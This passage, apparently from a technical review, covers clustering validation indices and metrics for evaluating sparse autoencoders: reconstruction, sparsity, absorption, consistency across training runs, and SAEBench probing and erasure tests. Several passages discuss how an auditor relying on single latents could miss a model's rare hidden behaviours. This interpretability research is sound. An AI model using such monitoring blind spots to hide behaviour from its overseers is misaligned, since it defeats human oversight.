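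The researchers then built series in which K stayed fixed and each grouping merged less similar groups than the one before. They also checked the external indices against the known order, and the indices failed to track it. The six indices based only on labels had average correlations of about −0.07 with the order for merged groups and just under 0.2 for split ones. Because these indices ignore the coordinates, they penalise merging two distant groups no more than merging two neighbouring ones of the same sizes, although it is a much worse error.

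The second test had also used CDistance, an external measure that takes the coordinates into account, and gave it three times the weight of any other. CDistance did somewhat better on the merged groups, with a correlation of 0.45, but not on the split ones. On the merged groups, its ranking also correlated at 0.96 with that of the point-biserial index, which did poorly against the known order. The point-biserial index may therefore have come first in the second test partly because CDistance ranks candidates in a similar way. When all the candidates have the same K, low agreement between an internal index and the labels may be due to a problem with the labels.

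### The shape an index expects

The simplest reason for disagreement is that the labeled groups have a shape the index scores poorly, such as one ring inside another. The usual solution is to choose an index that suits the shape, such as DBCV for dense regions of any form, but this requires some idea of the shape beforehand.

Simpson and colleagues' datasets contain only round groups, which favours the silhouette and similar indices, so they cannot show how much DBCV gains on other shapes. On round groups, DBCV did a little worse than the silhouette, with a mean correlation of 0.62 against 0.69, though its correlation fell to 0.44 for spectral clustering. For most of the other algorithms, someone unsure of the groups' shape could use DBCV with little loss in correlation.

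Some failures on difficult data may come from the algorithm rather than from a mismatch between the index and the data. In the third test, which used no algorithm, the properties of the data hardly changed which indices did best. Simpson and colleagues suggest that these properties matter largely because algorithms produce different candidates when groups overlap or noise is present. The silhouette's results in the first test fit this explanation. Its correlation rose with the number of coordinates when it found the best candidate and fell sharply when it didn't, often because the algorithm had produced no good groupings or only groupings of similar quality.

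### Classes that are not clusters

Real benchmark datasets usually come from classification, where people have assigned each object to a class. Färber, Günnemann and colleagues objected in *On Using Class-Labels in Evaluation of Clusterings* (2010) that these classes need not form clusters. Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues give two examples in *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets*. A class called "vehicle" may contain buses and cars, which look different enough to form two clusters. Leopards and cheetahs are separate classes but may look similar enough to form a single cluster. In both cases, an algorithm that finds the real clusters gets a low external score, and an internal index that favours its result appears to be wrong.

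One response is to use artificial data, as most of the benchmarks do, but then it is unclear how far the results apply to real data. Jeon and colleagues instead propose testing labelled datasets before using them as benchmarks. They score the class labels with an internal index, as if an algorithm had produced them, and treat a high score as a sign that the classes form clusters. Training a classifier to predict the labels would not be enough, because a classifier can learn to separate two classes even when they are halves of a single cluster.

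Ordinary internal indices are unsuitable for this, because their values also depend on the number of points, coordinates and classes. For example, distances between points tend to grow with the number of coordinates while their spread stays about the same. Take a point whose average distance is 1 to its own group and 2 to the nearest other group. Its silhouette is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If every distance grows by 8, the silhouette falls to (10 − 9)/10 = 0.1, although the difference between the two distances has not changed. Jeon and colleagues remove this effect by replacing distances with ratios of exponentials, such as

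eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Adding the same amount β to a and b multiplies the numerator and denominator by e^β, which cancels. Further adjustments account for the numbers of points and classes, and rescaling makes 0 mean the worst possible labelling of any dataset and 1 the best.

In experiments, the adjusted indices were better than the ordinary ones at identifying datasets whose classes form clusters. There was no direct way to check which datasets these were, so the experiments used how well a varied set of clustering algorithms recovered the classes as an estimate. The adjusted indices are useful for choosing datasets on which to compare clustering algorithms. Using them to choose datasets for comparing internal indices would be circular, because it would keep only the datasets where one internal index already agrees with the labels.

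### Several valid groupings and different purposes

The sixteen animals that could be grouped by appearance or by activity show that a dataset may have more than one sound grouping. If the labels record only one of them, an index that scores another higher will seem to fail. Using correlation reduces this problem, since an index is penalised little for giving a high score to a grouping close to the labels. But a grouping as different from the labels as the split into predators and non-predators would still count as bad.

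Simpson and colleagues reply that people use labels to state which kind of grouping they care about. On that view, low agreement with an expert's labels still shows that the index is a poor guide to what that expert wants, though it may be a good guide for someone else.

Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon argue that every judgement of a clustering depends on its end use, and that different uses need different methods of evaluation. They suggest building a taxonomy of clustering problems so that researchers could at least treat similar uses together. Arbelaitz and colleagues respond to the general argument for context-dependent evaluation by noting that general tests are still useful for some purposes, such as improving algorithms. They also expect tools that do well in general tests to be useful in particular applications.

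The benchmark results support part of each position. No index was best for every algorithm or every type of data, and Simpson and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to name a best index without specifying a class of problems. But some indices did badly almost everywhere. Simpson and colleagues found no case in their tests where they would choose Dunn or Davies–Bouldin over the alternatives. A general test can therefore rule out weak indices even if it cannot show which of the strong ones suits a given purpose.

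Differences in purpose cannot explain all of the disagreement either. In the 2025 benchmark, the labels record which distribution generated each point, and the groups are round, the shape most of the indices are meant to find. The best index still missed the best grouping in 43 per cent of cases on the new data.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Jon Kleinberg proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) that no clustering method can have three properties that each seem reasonable. The theorem concerns any function that takes the distances between two or more points and returns a grouping. The properties are:

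- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all the distances by the same positive number does not change the grouping.
- **Richness:** for every possible grouping, there is some set of distances for which the function returns it.
- **Consistency:** if the function returns a grouping, and the distances within its groups then shrink or stay the same while the distances between groups grow or stay the same, the function still returns that grouping.

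Richness, consistency and scale invariance conflict. By richness, there is a set of distances, D, for which the function puts every point in its own group. Every distance in D is then a distance between groups, so by consistency the function gives the same grouping for any set of distances that are all at least as large as those in D. Any other set of distances can be multiplied by a number big enough to make each distance at least as large as the corresponding one in D, and the function then puts every point in its own group. By scale invariance, it gives the same grouping without the multiplication. The function therefore gives this grouping for all distances, which contradicts richness.

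Any two of the properties can hold together. For example, single linkage that stops at a fixed number of groups is scale-invariant and consistent, but it lacks richness because it never returns a different number of groups.

Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman replied in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) that the conflict disappears if the axioms apply to a function that scores groupings instead of one that produces them. In Jeon and colleagues' summary, Ben-David and Ackerman require four things of such a score. It should not change when all the distances are multiplied by the same number. It should improve when groups become tighter or move further apart. Every grouping should get the best score under some set of distances. The score should not depend on the identities of the points.

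The consistency requirement is weaker in this form. The silhouette, for instance, meets it because tightening a group lowers a(i) and moving groups apart raises b(i). The argument against clustering functions no longer works, because the best grouping can change when distances increase. The increase may improve the score of the grouping that puts each point on its own but improve another grouping's score more.

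Kleinberg's theorem therefore does not rule out scoring groupings, and it does not explain why internal indices disagree with labels. The four axioms exclude some unreasonable scores but leave the user to choose among the rest. Jeon and colleagues note that standard internal indices already satisfy the axioms, yet in the benchmarks such indices can rank the same groupings very differently.

### Scores from different embedding spaces

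Ben-David and Ackerman's axioms concern groupings of one dataset with one set of distances. Deep clustering does not meet this condition, because each training run produces its own embedding space. A small example shows how Wang and Ye's theorem about comparing scores across two such spaces can hold even when the index works perfectly within each.

Suppose a good grouping scores 0.9 in one space and 0.6 in another, while a slightly worse grouping scores 0.8 and 0.5. The index ranks the two correctly within each space. But if the run that produced the first space ended with the worse grouping, and the run that produced the second ended with the better one, the researcher compares 0.8 with 0.6 and chooses the worse grouping. The scores differ between the spaces because the two networks spread the points apart by different amounts.

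Going back to the original data would give all the groupings a common space, but the large number of coordinates creates another problem. Wang and Ye cite a theorem that the nearest and farthest of a set of random points become almost equally distant as the number of coordinates grows. They conclude that the index tends to zero and stops distinguishing between groupings. Real images are far from random, so the effect may be weaker for them. The results were less extreme in the 2025 benchmark, where many indices did better as coordinates were added, up to a point, and then became more erratic. However, every added coordinate in that benchmark carried information about the groups.

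The remaining option is to score every grouping in several of the learned spaces, but even good spaces will rarely agree on a complete ranking. If an index orders 90 per cent of pairs correctly in each of two spaces, the two agree on a given pair with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Ten groupings make 45 pairs, and Wang and Ye's formula puts the probability of agreement on all of them at 0.82⁴⁵, or about 0.01 per cent. This estimate is too low because the formula treats the pairs as independent, whereas if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. Full agreement is still unlikely, which is why Wang and Ye combine scores from several spaces instead of relying on one.

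Wang and Ye's method first discards spaces in which the points show no sign of forming more than one cluster. It then sorts the remaining spaces into sets that give similar rankings of the groupings, computes a weighted average of the scores within each set, and uses the set with the highest average. Without labels, users can't directly check whether this set gives the most accurate rankings. The method makes the comparison fairer by scoring all the groupings in the same spaces, but it still relies on an internal index to choose those spaces.

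## Reconstruction, sparsity and consistency as internal criteria

Reconstruction loss and L0 are close to what an SAE's training minimises, so good values mainly show that training worked, much as a high Calinski–Harabasz index does for a k-means result. Consistency, meaning whether separate training runs find the same latents, is another internal criterion. It is not part of the loss, so it can reveal problems that reconstruction loss and L0 miss.

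### Reconstruction error

The mean squared error (MSE) is the reconstruction loss averaged over a set of activations:

MSE = mean of ‖x − x̂‖²

Its size depends on the network. If one layer's activations are ten times as long as another's, an equally accurate SAE has an MSE a hundred times as high. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a trivial method that always answers with the average activation, x̄. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained:

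FVU = (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than predicting the average activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report it as a normalised MSE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Other papers give the explained variance, which is 1 − FVU.

K-means also has an FVU if the centre of each group serves as the reconstruction of its points. In the notation of the Calinski–Harabasz index, it is W / (B + W). For the four corners of the rectangle, the FVU is 1/101 for the left–right grouping and 100/101 for the labelled one, and stretching the second coordinate swaps the two values. An SAE's FVU depends on scale in the same way, because directions in which the activations vary a lot contribute more to it. If a feature accounts for 0.1 per cent of the variance,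 leaving it out raises the FVU by only 0.001, even if the network relies on it heavily.

An SAE can also get a near-perfect FVU by using many latents at once. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so any 2,304 independent directions, together with their opposites, can rebuild every activation exactly, whether or not the directions mean anything.

### L0 and dead latents

L0 penalises that solution:

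L0 = mean number of latents with hᵢ > 0

But an SAE whose latents never activate has the lowest L0 possible, so the score is only useful next to a measure of reconstruction.

Training cannot minimise L0 directly because L0 is a count, and a tiny change in a weight usually leaves it unchanged, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow. The standard loss instead penalises the sum of the latents' values, using the term λ‖h‖₁. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) show in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that this penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose an activation consists of one feature with strength 1, and the SAE has one latent that points in exactly the right direction. With λ = 1, training minimises (1 − h)² + h, which is lowest at h = 1/2. The latent's value is then half the true strength, although the full strength would have given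 the same L0 and no reconstruction error.

The L1 penalty, used as a substitute for L0, can also be lowered without making the latents sparser. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of each decoder column halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or L0. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one.

TopK SAEs keep only the k largest latents, so the researcher sets L0 by choosing k, and L0 provides no evidence about the quality of the result.

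Some latents stop activating altogether during training. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens:

dead share = number of dead latents / number of all latents

"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" reports that up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7 per cent in its largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. This reduction came partly from an added loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. A low share of dead latents shows that an SAE uses its capacity, but not how well. A latent counts as alive if it activates just once in 10 million tokens, and one revived to fit leftover error need not match any feature of the network.

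### Loss recovered

Reconstruction error treats all mistakes of the same size alike, whereas the network may be sensitive to some and indifferent to others. To measure the effect on the network, researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction while the language model is running, and check how much worse it predicts the next token. They measure prediction by cross-entropy (CE), the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define the score as

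loss recovered = 1 − (CE with SAE − CE original) / (CE with zeros − CE original)

where "with zeros" means replacing the whole activation with zeros. A perfect SAE scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0.

This score is a borderline internal criterion. Computing it requires the activations and a run through the rest of the network, but no labels, because the next tokens are already in the text.

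Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the SAE spliced in is 3.3, and the loss with zeros is 12.0. Then

loss recovered = 1 − (3.3 − 3.0) / (12.0 − 3.0) = 1 − 0.3/9.0 ≈ 0.967

The score is high mostly because zeroing the activation damages the model so badly. The resulting loss of 12.0 is worse than the loss of about 10.8 from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens. Against this baseline, even an SAE that raised the loss to 4.0 would score 0.89. The damage from the SAE is easier to see without the baseline. A rise of 0.3 in the loss multiplies the typical probability of the right token by e^−0.3, or about 0.74, which is a drop of about a quarter.

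In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed converting the loss into the amount of compute needed to train a language model that predicts equally well. When they spliced their largest SAE into GPT-4, the loss recovered was 98.2 per cent, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. The compute figure gives a much better idea of how much the SAE leaves out, though it is harder to calculate because it requires the losses of a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute.

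Both versions average over ordinary text, which is a problem for an auditor looking for something rare. If a hidden behaviour affects one token in 100,000 and the SAE raises the loss on those tokens by 10, the average loss rises by 0.0001. In the example above, loss recovered would fall by about 0.00001.

### The sparsity–fidelity frontier

An SAE can reconstruct more accurately by using more latents, so researchers train several SAEs of the same design with different values of λ or k and plot reconstruction against L0. The curve through the best results is the design's frontier. By this standard, one design is better than another if it reconstructs more accurately at every L0.

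Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the sparsity-fidelity frontiers of the standard SAE and their Gated SAE, which calculates separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The Gated SAE needed about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity, even though they gave the standard SAEs 50 per cent more latents to equalise training compute. They also had people rate the interpretability of latents from both designs without knowing which design each came from. The ratings were similar despite the Gated SAE's large gain on the frontier, but the study was too small to determine whether either design was more interpretable.

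The frontier also does not account for dictionary size. More latents make it easier to reach a low error at the same L0, so Gao and colleagues do not consider it fair to compare the MSE of dictionaries of different sizes. With unlimited latents, there is a trivial solution in which only one latent is active at a time.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose the network has two features, with directions u and v at right angles, and mixes them in every proportion:

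x = cos(t)·u + sin(t)·v, with t between 0° and 90°

A faithful dictionary has two latents, one for u and one for v, and both are active on almost every input, so L0 is 2. Another dictionary has 90 latents, spaced one degree apart, and activates only the one nearest the input. No activation is more than half a degree from a latent, so the squared error is at most sin²(0.5°), or about 0.00008. This second dictionary has half the L0 and almost no error, but each of its latents represents a narrow range of mixtures, such as everything between 41° and 42°, and none identifies u or v.

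Gao and colleagues note that, with their choice of starting weights, an infinitely wide SAE would be optimal before training. Real SAEs are far from this limit, because the number of latents needed to cover every direction grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the same effect can occur on a smaller scale when an SAE gives a common combination of features its own direction.

### Feature absorption

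This trick helps when one feature is a special case of another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls two features parent and child if the parent is present whenever the child is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "the word *short*".

Suppose a parent feature is present on 30 per cent of inputs and a child feature on 10 per cent, always together with the parent. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature. In a merged dictionary, the child's latent points along the sum of the two features' directions, and the parent's latent is off whenever the child is present.

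| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, faithful | Active latents, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 70% | none | none |
| Parent only | 20% | parent | parent |
| Parent and child | 10% | parent and child | child |
| Average (L0) | | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so reconstruction error does not distinguish them. The merged dictionary has a lower L0 and would be chosen on sparsity, but it is worse because its parent latent is active on only two thirds of the inputs that contain the parent (20 per cent of all inputs, rather than 30).

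The usual training penalty also favours the merged latent. If both features have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, one value of √2 replaces two values of 1. The average penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.20 + 0.10 × √2, or about 0.34. In a TopK SAE, which has no penalty, merging frees one of the k places for another latent, which can lower the reconstruction error.

Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial activations made from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only when another did, the SAE learned the merged solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

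Chanin and colleagues then found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent appeared to represent "starts with S", but it stayed off for the word "short", while a latent for variants of "short" was active. This second latent's direction pointed only about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the main latent's did, but the second latent was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of that feature. When they removed this component from the second latent, it no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

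Absorption appeared in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs tested, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not eliminate it. The score used to measure absorption requires a labelled parent feature, so it is a label-based metric.

Absorption leaves the information about the parent in the dictionary, where someone who adds up the directions of all the active latents can still recover it, but someone who monitors a single latent because of its name can miss it. If an SAE had a latent for misleading advice and another for misleading advice about loans, an auditor who watched only the first might never see the misleading advice about loans.

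### Agreement between training runs

Analysts often check a clustering by running the algorithm again, with different starting centres or another sample of the data, to see whether the same groups come back. Researchers can test SAEs in a similar way by repeating the training with different random starting weights. If the latents correspond to real features of the network, they should reappear.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should report this consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their score, PW-MCC, pairs every latent in one dictionary with exactly one latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and then takes the average:

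PW-MCC = (1/M) · max over pairings σ of Σᵢ |cos(vᵢ, v′σ(i))|

M is the number of latents, vᵢ is the direction of latent i in the first dictionary, and v′σ(i) is the direction of the latent matched to it in the second. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so two dictionaries that differ only in the order of their latents score 1. Unlike the adjusted Rand index, PW-MCC has no correction for chance, but chance adds little to the score. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.15.

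For TopK SAEs, Song and colleagues obtained consistency scores of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, suggest that features are much less consistent. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features recurred in a second run, compared with 42 per cent in a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M. Even with nine runs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run appeared in no other.

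Consistency can detect that a sparse autoencoder's latents have not yet settled, while someone who watched only reconstruction error might stop training long before they do. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was generally very close to the reference by 25 million. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, however, the share of latents that closely matched a latent in the reference was 2 per cent at 5 million, 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million.

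### Why the figures differ

PW-MCC is an average, so a pair of latents with a cosine of 0.65 still adds 0.65 to the total. Paulo and Belrose instead count shared features. They pair the latents twice, once by decoder directions and once by the encoder weights that determine when each latent activates. A feature counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. If half of all pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but at most half of the features would count as shared.

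Ghosh and colleagues applied several measures to the same two SAEs, one trained on 5 million activations and the other on 500 million. The average decoder cosine was 0.45. The encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67 per cent of the latents, but only 2 per cent also met the threshold of 0.7.

The choice of measure probably does not explain the whole gap. Song and colleagues sorted the matched pairs from two of their TopK SAEs by cosine, and 83 per cent were above 0.58. Together with an average of 0.82, this implies that more than half were above 0.7. Requiring the encoders to match as well would lower that share, but the two studies' SAEs also differed. Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each design and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia-160M, that was 20 active latents, the smallest number they tried, in a dictionary of 16,384. Paulo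 and Belrose used larger dictionaries and a different part of the network, and they found that overlap falls as either the dictionary or the number of active latents grows. The 0.80 therefore comes from an SAE tuned for consistency, while the 30 per cent comes from a much larger SAE that was not selected for consistency. The two studies also disagree about whether TopK SAEs are more consistent than ReLU ones.

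### What inconsistent latents represent

A latent that fails to reappear is not necessarily noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. About half of the latents reappeared in nearly every run, and about a tenth reappeared in almost none. More training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8 per cent.

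The unstable latents were active less often, and many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Removing them did little harm to reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs describe one region with different sets of axes, just as different pairs of directions can describe every point in a plane.

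A test of this explanation used artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared in about a quarter of runs. The result shows that shared planes can cause instability, but not that they cause all of it in real networks.

Spare capacity can have a similar effect. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 known features. The best-matching latent for each known feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to it, but PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. The SAEs had several good latents for the same feature, and different runs produced different sets of them.

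Consistency can also conflict with reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80, the explained variance rose from 0.86 to 0.90, but the share of stable latents fell from 62 to 50 per cent. They avoided this trade-off by collecting the most stable latents from many runs into one SAE and training it briefly. That SAE reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one. Song and colleagues saw no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency in their experiments.

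### Stable results that are wrong

Consistency distinguishes a trained network from a random one more reliably than automated descriptions of latents do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. Researchers should therefore be suspicious of an SAE with very few stable latents.

High consistency is weaker evidence. If points are scattered uniformly over a long, thin rectangle, almost every run of k-means with two groups splits it across the middle, even though the data contain no groups. The runs agree because they minimise the same error on data of the same shape, as SAE runs also do. In the parent and child example, merging lowers the loss, so successful training should produce the merged dictionary every time. PW-MCC would then be 1, even though the parent latent would miss a third of its cases in every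 run.

Song and colleagues prove that two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from order and scale, if both reconstruct the data perfectly and meet certain other conditions. One condition is that the data cover the possible combinations of latents well enough. A parent and child violate this condition because the child never occurs without the parent. The theorem also assumes k × C(M, k)² examples, where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from M. For 20 active latents out of 16,384, this is more than 10¹³⁰ examples. Song and colleagues therefore treat agreement on real activations as an observation, not a guaranteed result, and warn that consistent latents can still misrepresent the network.

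These experiments also varied little besides the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose, for example, trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. A latent that reflects a quirk of that data could reappear in every run but vanish if the SAEs were trained on different documents.

Common patterns are easier to reproduce than rare ones. In one of Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, latents active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active ones. An auditor who kept only the consistent latents would discard many of the rare ones, some of which might represent a hidden behaviour that the model seldom shows.

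## Metrics that compare features with labels

A dictionary can score well on reconstruction, sparsity and consistency even if its latents don't mean what their names suggest. To check whether a latent stands for a particular concept, researchers need texts already labeled for that concept. *SAEBench* contains most of the procedures for this check. Some only read the latents' values, while others delete latents or change the network's own computation, so what a high score shows depends on the procedure.

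### Probing with a few latents

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. K-sparse probing lets the probe see only k latents. Karvonen and colleagues built 35 yes-or-no tasks from five existing datasets, whose labels include the profession of the person in a biography, the category of a product review and the programming language of a file. Each task has four steps:

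1. Run the texts through the network and the SAE, and average each latent's value over the tokens of each text.
2. Compare each latent's mean on texts that have the label with its mean on texts that don't, and keep the k latents with the largest difference.
3. Train a logistic regression, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of those k values, on 4,000 texts.
4. Measure its accuracy on 1,000 other texts.

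High accuracy at k = 1 means that a single latent's activation correlates with the concept in these texts. The latent may still represent something else that often occurs with the concept. If most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, a latent for female pronouns will predict "nurse" fairly well. The score also gives no evidence that the network uses the latent, because the procedure only reads activations.

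Probing can detect a fault that reconstruction and L0 miss. In the merged dictionary for the parent and child features, for example, the parent latent misses a third of the parent feature's cases. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, a probe that uses only that latent is 83 per cent accurate, compared with 100 per cent for the faithful dictionary. With k = 2, the probe can also use the child's latent, and the difference disappears.

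Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) collected a much larger set of 113 tasks. Some are hard, such as telling whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Their probe reads the latents at the last token instead of averaging over the text. They measure its success by the AUC, the probability that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. *SAEBench* later added a version of this test called sae-probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes sae-probes alongside the older metrics.

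Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help someone who could also train an ordinary classifier on the activations. Their study was a task-based test because it included that comparison. Someone who uses only the SAE scores, without the classifier baseline, to rank SAEs is using a label-based metric.

### The absorption score

The absorption score measures how often a latent stays off because another latent has taken over part of its feature. The labels are the first letters of tokens made of English letters, so labeling requires no human judgment. Karvonen and colleagues begin by training a logistic regression for each letter to detect, from the network's activations, whether a token starts with that letter. The regression's weights give a direction p, which they treat as the network's true direction for the letter.

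K-sparse probing then finds the letter's main latent. An SAE may reasonably use several latents for one letter, for example one for capitals and one for lower case, so the procedure looks for more. It measures each probe by its F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the probe finds. If adding another latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, that latent counts as a main latent too.

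An active latent with value hᵢ and direction vᵢ contributes hᵢ(vᵢ · p) to the letter's direction. The procedure looks for tokens on which the logistic regression detects the letter but the main latents contribute less than the activation contains. On those tokens, the score is

absorption = C_other / (C_main + C_other)

where C_main is the contribution of the main latents and C_other is the total of the positive contributions from all other latents. If the main latents contribute 6 and the others 3, absorption is 1/3. It is 1 if the main latents are off and others supply the letter. All other tokens that the logistic regression classifies correctly score 0. *SAEBench* reports one minus the average, so that higher is better.

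Chanin and colleagues originally also required that removing the absorbing latent harm the network's spelling. This test worked only in early and middle layers, because the network moves the information to another token in later layers. Karvonen and colleagues dropped the requirement, so their version measures activations without changing the network.

The 0.03 rule limits what the score can detect. Suppose the main latent misses a share r of a letter's tokens, another latent is active on exactly those tokens, and neither is active on other letters' tokens. Adding the second latent raises F1 by r/(2 − r), which exceeds 0.03 once r is above about 6 per cent. The procedure then treats the second latent as a legitimate split and finds no absorption. In the parent and child example, r is a third, so the measured absorption would be zero. A good score is therefore better evidence against many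 small exceptions, such as single words, than against one large exception. *Tree SAE* (2026) measures the rate of splitting separately, which helps fill this gap.

### Removing latents from a probe's input

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced two metrics that measure how deleting latents affects a probe. They adapted both from SHIFT, a method in which a person reviews the latents that influence a classifier and removes the irrelevant ones.

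Spurious correlation removal (SCR) needs texts with two labels, such as biographies that record both profession and gender. A probe learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender instead of profession. A second probe learns to predict gender alone. The procedure then ranks the latents by their effect on the gender probe:

effect = (v · P) × (mean value for one gender − mean value for the other)

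Here v is the latent's direction and P is the gender probe's weights. The procedure sets the top n latents to zero and tests the biased probe on a balanced set, which also includes female professors and male nurses. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

SCR = (A_removed − A_biased) / (A_best − A_biased)

A_biased and A_removed are the biased probe's accuracy before and after the deletion, and A_best is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If deletion raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.82 and the best probe gets 0.94, SCR is 0.5. *SAEBench* uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories, where review sentiment replaces gender.

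The 2024 version could also use a language model to judge which latents were irrelevant, as a person does in SHIFT. SCR scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, and *SAEBench* omits the filter to reduce cost and avoid the judge's biases.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only one label per text. *SAEBench* takes five professions, trains a probe for each, and finds the latents that contribute most to each probe. It deletes one profession's latents at a time and measures how much accuracy every probe loses:

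TPP = mean loss of the targeted probe − mean loss of the other probes

If deleting the accountant latents lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 0.25 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.02 on average, the difference is 0.23. *SAEBench* repeats this for the other professions and for five product categories.

A high score on either metric shows that a small group of latents holds most of the information a linear probe can use to detect one concept, and little of what it needs for the others. Karvonen and colleagues argue that deletion is a strict test because it removes a concept only if every latent that carries the concept is deleted. Pushing a few latents hard, by contrast, can change a network's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many more.

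A low score is harder to interpret, because n may simply have been too small. For an SAE with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin obtained a mean TPP of 0.03 with 10 latents deleted and 0.35 with 500. Both metrics change the stored activations that the probe receives and don't run the network again, so they can't show that the network itself relies on the deleted latents.

### Changing the network's own computation

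*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity in the network's activations without changing the others. Its labels are known facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It generally uses only facts the network already gets right.

With an SAE, the test might start with the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". The procedure copies the values of selected latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", rebuilds the activation, puts it back into the network and lets the network finish the sentence. Cause is the share of tests in which the answer changes to the one for Tokyo, here "Asia". Isolation is the share of tests on other attributes in which the answer stays the same. For instance, the network should still answer that people in Paris speak French. The final score is

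Disentangle = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

This average can be about 0.5 even when a method separates nothing. Copying nothing gives a Cause of 0 and an Isolation of 1, while copying the whole activation gives roughly the reverse.

A high score supports a stronger conclusion than probing does, because the network's answers change. It shows that the network uses these latents for this attribute and that they have little effect on the others. It doesn't show that a person could find the latents by reading their names, since *SAEBench* selects them with a supervised search over 7,000 examples. A perfect score also isn't always possible. A city's country determines its continent, so a network that works out the continent from the country would fail Isolation even with a perfect dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues therefore give a supervised method's score of 0.87 on the same test as a reference point.

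The unlearning score measures whether deactivating some latents can suppress dangerous knowledge. Its labels are the correct answers to WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology. Karvonen and colleagues compare how often each latent is active on biology texts and on Wikipedia articles. They discard the latents that are active too often on Wikipedia and keep the 10 or 20 that are active most often on biology. Whenever one of these activates, they replace its value with a large negative number.

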